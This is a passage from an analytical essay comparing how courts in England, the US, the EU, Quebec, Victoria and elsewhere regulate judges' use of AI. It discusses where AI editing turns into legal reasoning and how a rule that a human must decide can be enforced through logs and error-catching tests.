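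An objection based on the quality of AI legal reasoning gets weaker as the models improve. GPT-5's perfect score on the car accident problem already counts against that objection, although the Polish exam papers show why a judge might still be wary.

Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, issued the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* on 9 October 2026, shortly before he became Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice. Its restrictions do not depend on how good the models are. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that the statement prohibits AI from determining outcomes or displacing judicial reasoning, the assessment of evidence or the exercise of discretion. A steering group must assess new tools and uses before they go ahead. Rose's *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (2026) reports that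 judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have no web access.

Much now depends on the meaning of "displacing". A recommendation on the cap arguably displaces nothing if the judge weighs it before accepting it. On that reading, England has specified the tools and set an outer limit, but lets judges choose how to work within them.

FedScoop reports that the American federal judiciary sent its courts interim guidance on 31 July 2025 that permits the use of AI. The guidance has not been published, but InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), relaying a Reuters story, says it tells judges not to delegate core judicial functions and to check any AI output. A task force is working through more than 60 further issues, and additional guidance may follow within a year.

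Xavier Rodriguez, the Texas judge who tested AI drafting, said in Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026) that each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own policy. In the Northwestern survey, Jaitley and colleagues found that one judge in three permitted AI in chambers and one in four had no official policy. Two companies suing over identical contracts in different districts could therefore have judges who work under different rules. Some states have more uniform rules. According to Law360's *NY State Courts Release AI Rules For Judges, Staff*, New York's policy is mandatory for every judge in its court system, which includes the judges of its Commercial Division.

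### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. As CEPEJ explains, the high-risk category includes systems intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. Courts can still use such systems if the systems meet stringent requirements. The Victorian Law Reform Commission describes the work outside this category as purely ancillary administration, such as removing names from judgments before publication or handling messages between staff.

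This rule draws the line in a different place from the others. The high-risk category includes both a tool that finds earlier rulings on "wilful default" and one that recommends applying the cap, although the first leaves the judge nearly all the work and the second may leave almost none. Software that shortens a judgment is harder to classify. It doesn't research or interpret the law, but it can change a finding of fact, which is more than administration.

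Whether a system belongs in the category also depends on its intended use. A product that a company sells to courts for legal analysis clearly belongs. A general chatbot that a judge starts using privately may not if its developer never meant it for judges, even though this kind of use most needs supervision.

Under the Act, "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity", but this wording provides no way to tell whether a judge weighed a recommendation or merely signed it.

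### Legal force and commercial cases

| Rule | Legal force | Commercial cases |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Statute | Same category for all courts |
| New South Wales, 2024 | Chief justice's guidelines for judges | Same for all courts |
| Victoria, 2026 | Court guidelines, partly in mandatory terms | No separate rule |
| Quebec, 2026 | Advice | No separate rule |
| Council of Europe, 2025 | Advice to governments and courts | Pilots in simple money claims first |
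| China, 2022, restated 2026 | Policy of the top court | No distinction in the restatement |
| England, 2025 and 2026 | Guidance and a policy statement | Same for all courts |
| US federal courts, 2025 | Unpublished interim guidance, plus local policies | Depends on the district |

Strictly worded rules are not always binding. Quebec's guidelines say that AI "must not" be used to settle an outcome, but the Cour supérieure du Québec's announcement of them, *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), calls them recommendations. The province's case law is firmer. BLG's *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* (2026) reads the April ruling on invented authorities as guidance for judicial decisions as well as arbitral awards.

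CEPEJ comes closest to treating some business disputes differently. It proposes pilots in payment orders, claims for fixed sums and small trials, provided all the evidence is in documents. These cases are suitable mostly because there is little to argue about, and the amount matters less. An unpaid €4 million invoice that nobody disputes may suit AI better than a €40,000 dispute over "wilful default".

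Commercial courts should arguably have a rule that lets the parties approve particular uses of AI at an early hearing, but the rule could not let them waive the requirement that the judge decide the case.

### Four requests to the system

Suppose the judge in the supply case has written a provisional judgment lifting the cap and is considering asking the AI system for one of four things. Few of the rules address these requests directly, so several of the answers about what is allowed are interpretations.

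| Request | Quebec | Victoria | Council of Europe | England | US federal courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten my draft | No | Probably | Yes, with disclosure | Yes, with an approved tool | Depends on local policy |
| List the weaknesses in my reasoning | No | Unclear | Probably, with disclosure | Probably, with an approved tool | Depends on local policy |
| Propose an outcome | No | Probably not | Only in standardised cases | Doubtful | Doubtful |
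| Write reasons for my outcome | No | Unclear | Only in standardised cases | Doubtful | Depends on local policy |

Quebec refuses the first request because a draft judgment is confidential, and the other three because they also involve legal reasoning. New South Wales would refuse all four.

In Victoria, judges may use AI to proofread their drafts. Using it to shorten them goes a little further. It is less certain whether judges may ask AI to check drafts and comment on them. The Law Reform Commission thought that a ban on AI decision-making would also prevent this, but the court's guidelines do not mention it.

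England would probably allow the second request, because Birss himself uses the judiciary's chatbot to look for inconsistencies in his finished judgments. The 2025 guidance advises against using AI for legal analysis, but its stated reason concerns public chatbots.

For the third request, the answer under both the English and American rules depends on whether the judge seriously weighs the proposal, which only the judge can know. In this example, the judge already has a provisional view, so the danger of anchoring is smaller.

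Court rules differ most on the fourth request. Shenzhen built its system around it, while Quebec expressly advises against it. Both assume that the judge decides first, but Shenzhen treats the reasons as a way of presenting the decision, and Quebec regards writing them as part of making it. Quebec has the better argument on a contested point such as the cap, where writing the reasons tests the decision. Its argument is much weaker for an undisputed invoice, where there is little to test.

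### Where editing turns into reasoning

Rules that allow AI editing but not AI reasoning work only if a judge can tell the two apart. Suppose a judge's draft contains this sentence: "The managers knew that selling the goods elsewhere would break the contract, although I accept that they hoped to make up the deliveries later and had no wish to harm the manufacturer." The AI system shortens it to: "The managers knowingly broke the contract, but did not wish to harm the manufacturer."

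The new sentence is accurate and reads better, but it drops a finding in the supplier's favour. On appeal, the supplier might argue that a company which expects to catch up on its deliveries is not in wilful default, and the judgment no longer contains the finding that would have supported this argument. By contrast, if the system cuts "I have come to the view, not without some hesitation, that" to "I find that", it probably changes nothing of legal importance.

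A useful test is whether the edit would change what either party could say on appeal. To apply it, the judge must compare the two versions line by line, which uses up some of the time the software saved. Quebec's guidelines note that checking can cancel out an apparent gain in efficiency.

Summaries raise the same difficulty. Quebec's guidelines allow AI to help with descriptive selection, which reports who said what and in what order, but not with normative selection, which picks out what is relevant or credible. Yet reducing a manager's 80 pages of testimony to two means deciding what to leave out, which requires some idea of what is relevant. The judge can check every sentence of the summary against the transcript and still not notice that the manager's remark that the customer was "furious" is missing. The distinction works best when the summary serves as an index to testimony the judge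 has already heard.

Criticism of a draft ruling is even harder to classify. If the system points out that the draft never mentions another clause containing the words "wilful misconduct", it has found an inconsistency, as a proofreader might, but this may also be the best argument against the result. Strict rules exclude such a comment along with everything else, even though it makes the judge think more. However, a list of the draft's weaknesses only pushes the judge away from its result, because the judge doesn't see the criticisms that the system could have made of the opposite ruling.

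### Enforcing the rule that a human must decide

Such a rule can be enforced only if someone other than the judge can detect a breach. The English position statement requires the judge to review, verify and approve every AI output, but English judges generally don't have to describe their preparatory work, and nobody can tell from a signed judgment whether the review took place. Quebec's guidelines come with an optional checklist on which judges answer whether they formed an independent analysis first and kept a record of it, but nobody collects the answers.

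The Supreme Court of Victoria opposed restricting judges' use of AI to support decisions or requiring them to disclose it. It told the Law Reform Commission that its reasons "stand on their own" and that an appeal can correct any errors in them. But an appeal will not reveal that an AI system wrote an accurate judgment that no human considered, which is the problem such rules are meant to address.

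A judge's own review procedure does not guarantee that errors will be caught, either. The D.C. Bar's *Guardrails First* notes that the judges in the CorMedix and Mississippi cases both said the faulty drafts had not gone through their review procedures.

Courts can enforce rules about tools more easily. A court's technical staff can check which programs are on its computers, where the data goes and whether a tool can reach the web. Software can also make judges work in a set order, as Shenzhen's does by requiring a provisional outcome before it unlocks the draft. But a judge could enter that outcome in ten seconds. Courts also can't see what judges type into their private phones.

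CEPEJ recommends that courts document any use of generative AI in judicial decision-making, and says that the parties have a right to know which elements of a ruling AI assisted with. It also calls for systems whose workings an auditor can trace. These recommendations are not binding until a country adopts them.

Records would reveal some breaches. If a log showed that the judge signed a forty-page draft four minutes after the system produced it, an appeal court could safely conclude that nobody had read it, and so that the judge had not decided the case. A gap of two hours would show very little, because the judge might have spent it on something else, and no log can prove that the judge did decide. If a court's president can read the logs, a judge who often rejects the system's advice might come under pressure to explain why. Opening them only when a judgment gives cause for concern would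 reduce that risk.

A court can also measure whether human review works without investigating any particular judge. It could give its judges recommendations in closed cases, some with serious errors planted in them, and count how many they catch. If *e* is the share of real recommendations that contain a serious error and *c* is the share of such errors that judges catch, then the share that gets past them is:

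$$r = e(1 - c)$$

If 5% of recommendations contain errors and judges catch 60% of them, 2% of recommendations would lead to a flawed ruling. The court could then decide separately whether that rate is acceptable for fixed-sum claims and for disputes like the supply case. The true rate would probably be higher, because judges who know they are taking part in an exercise will check more carefully than they do under their normal workload.
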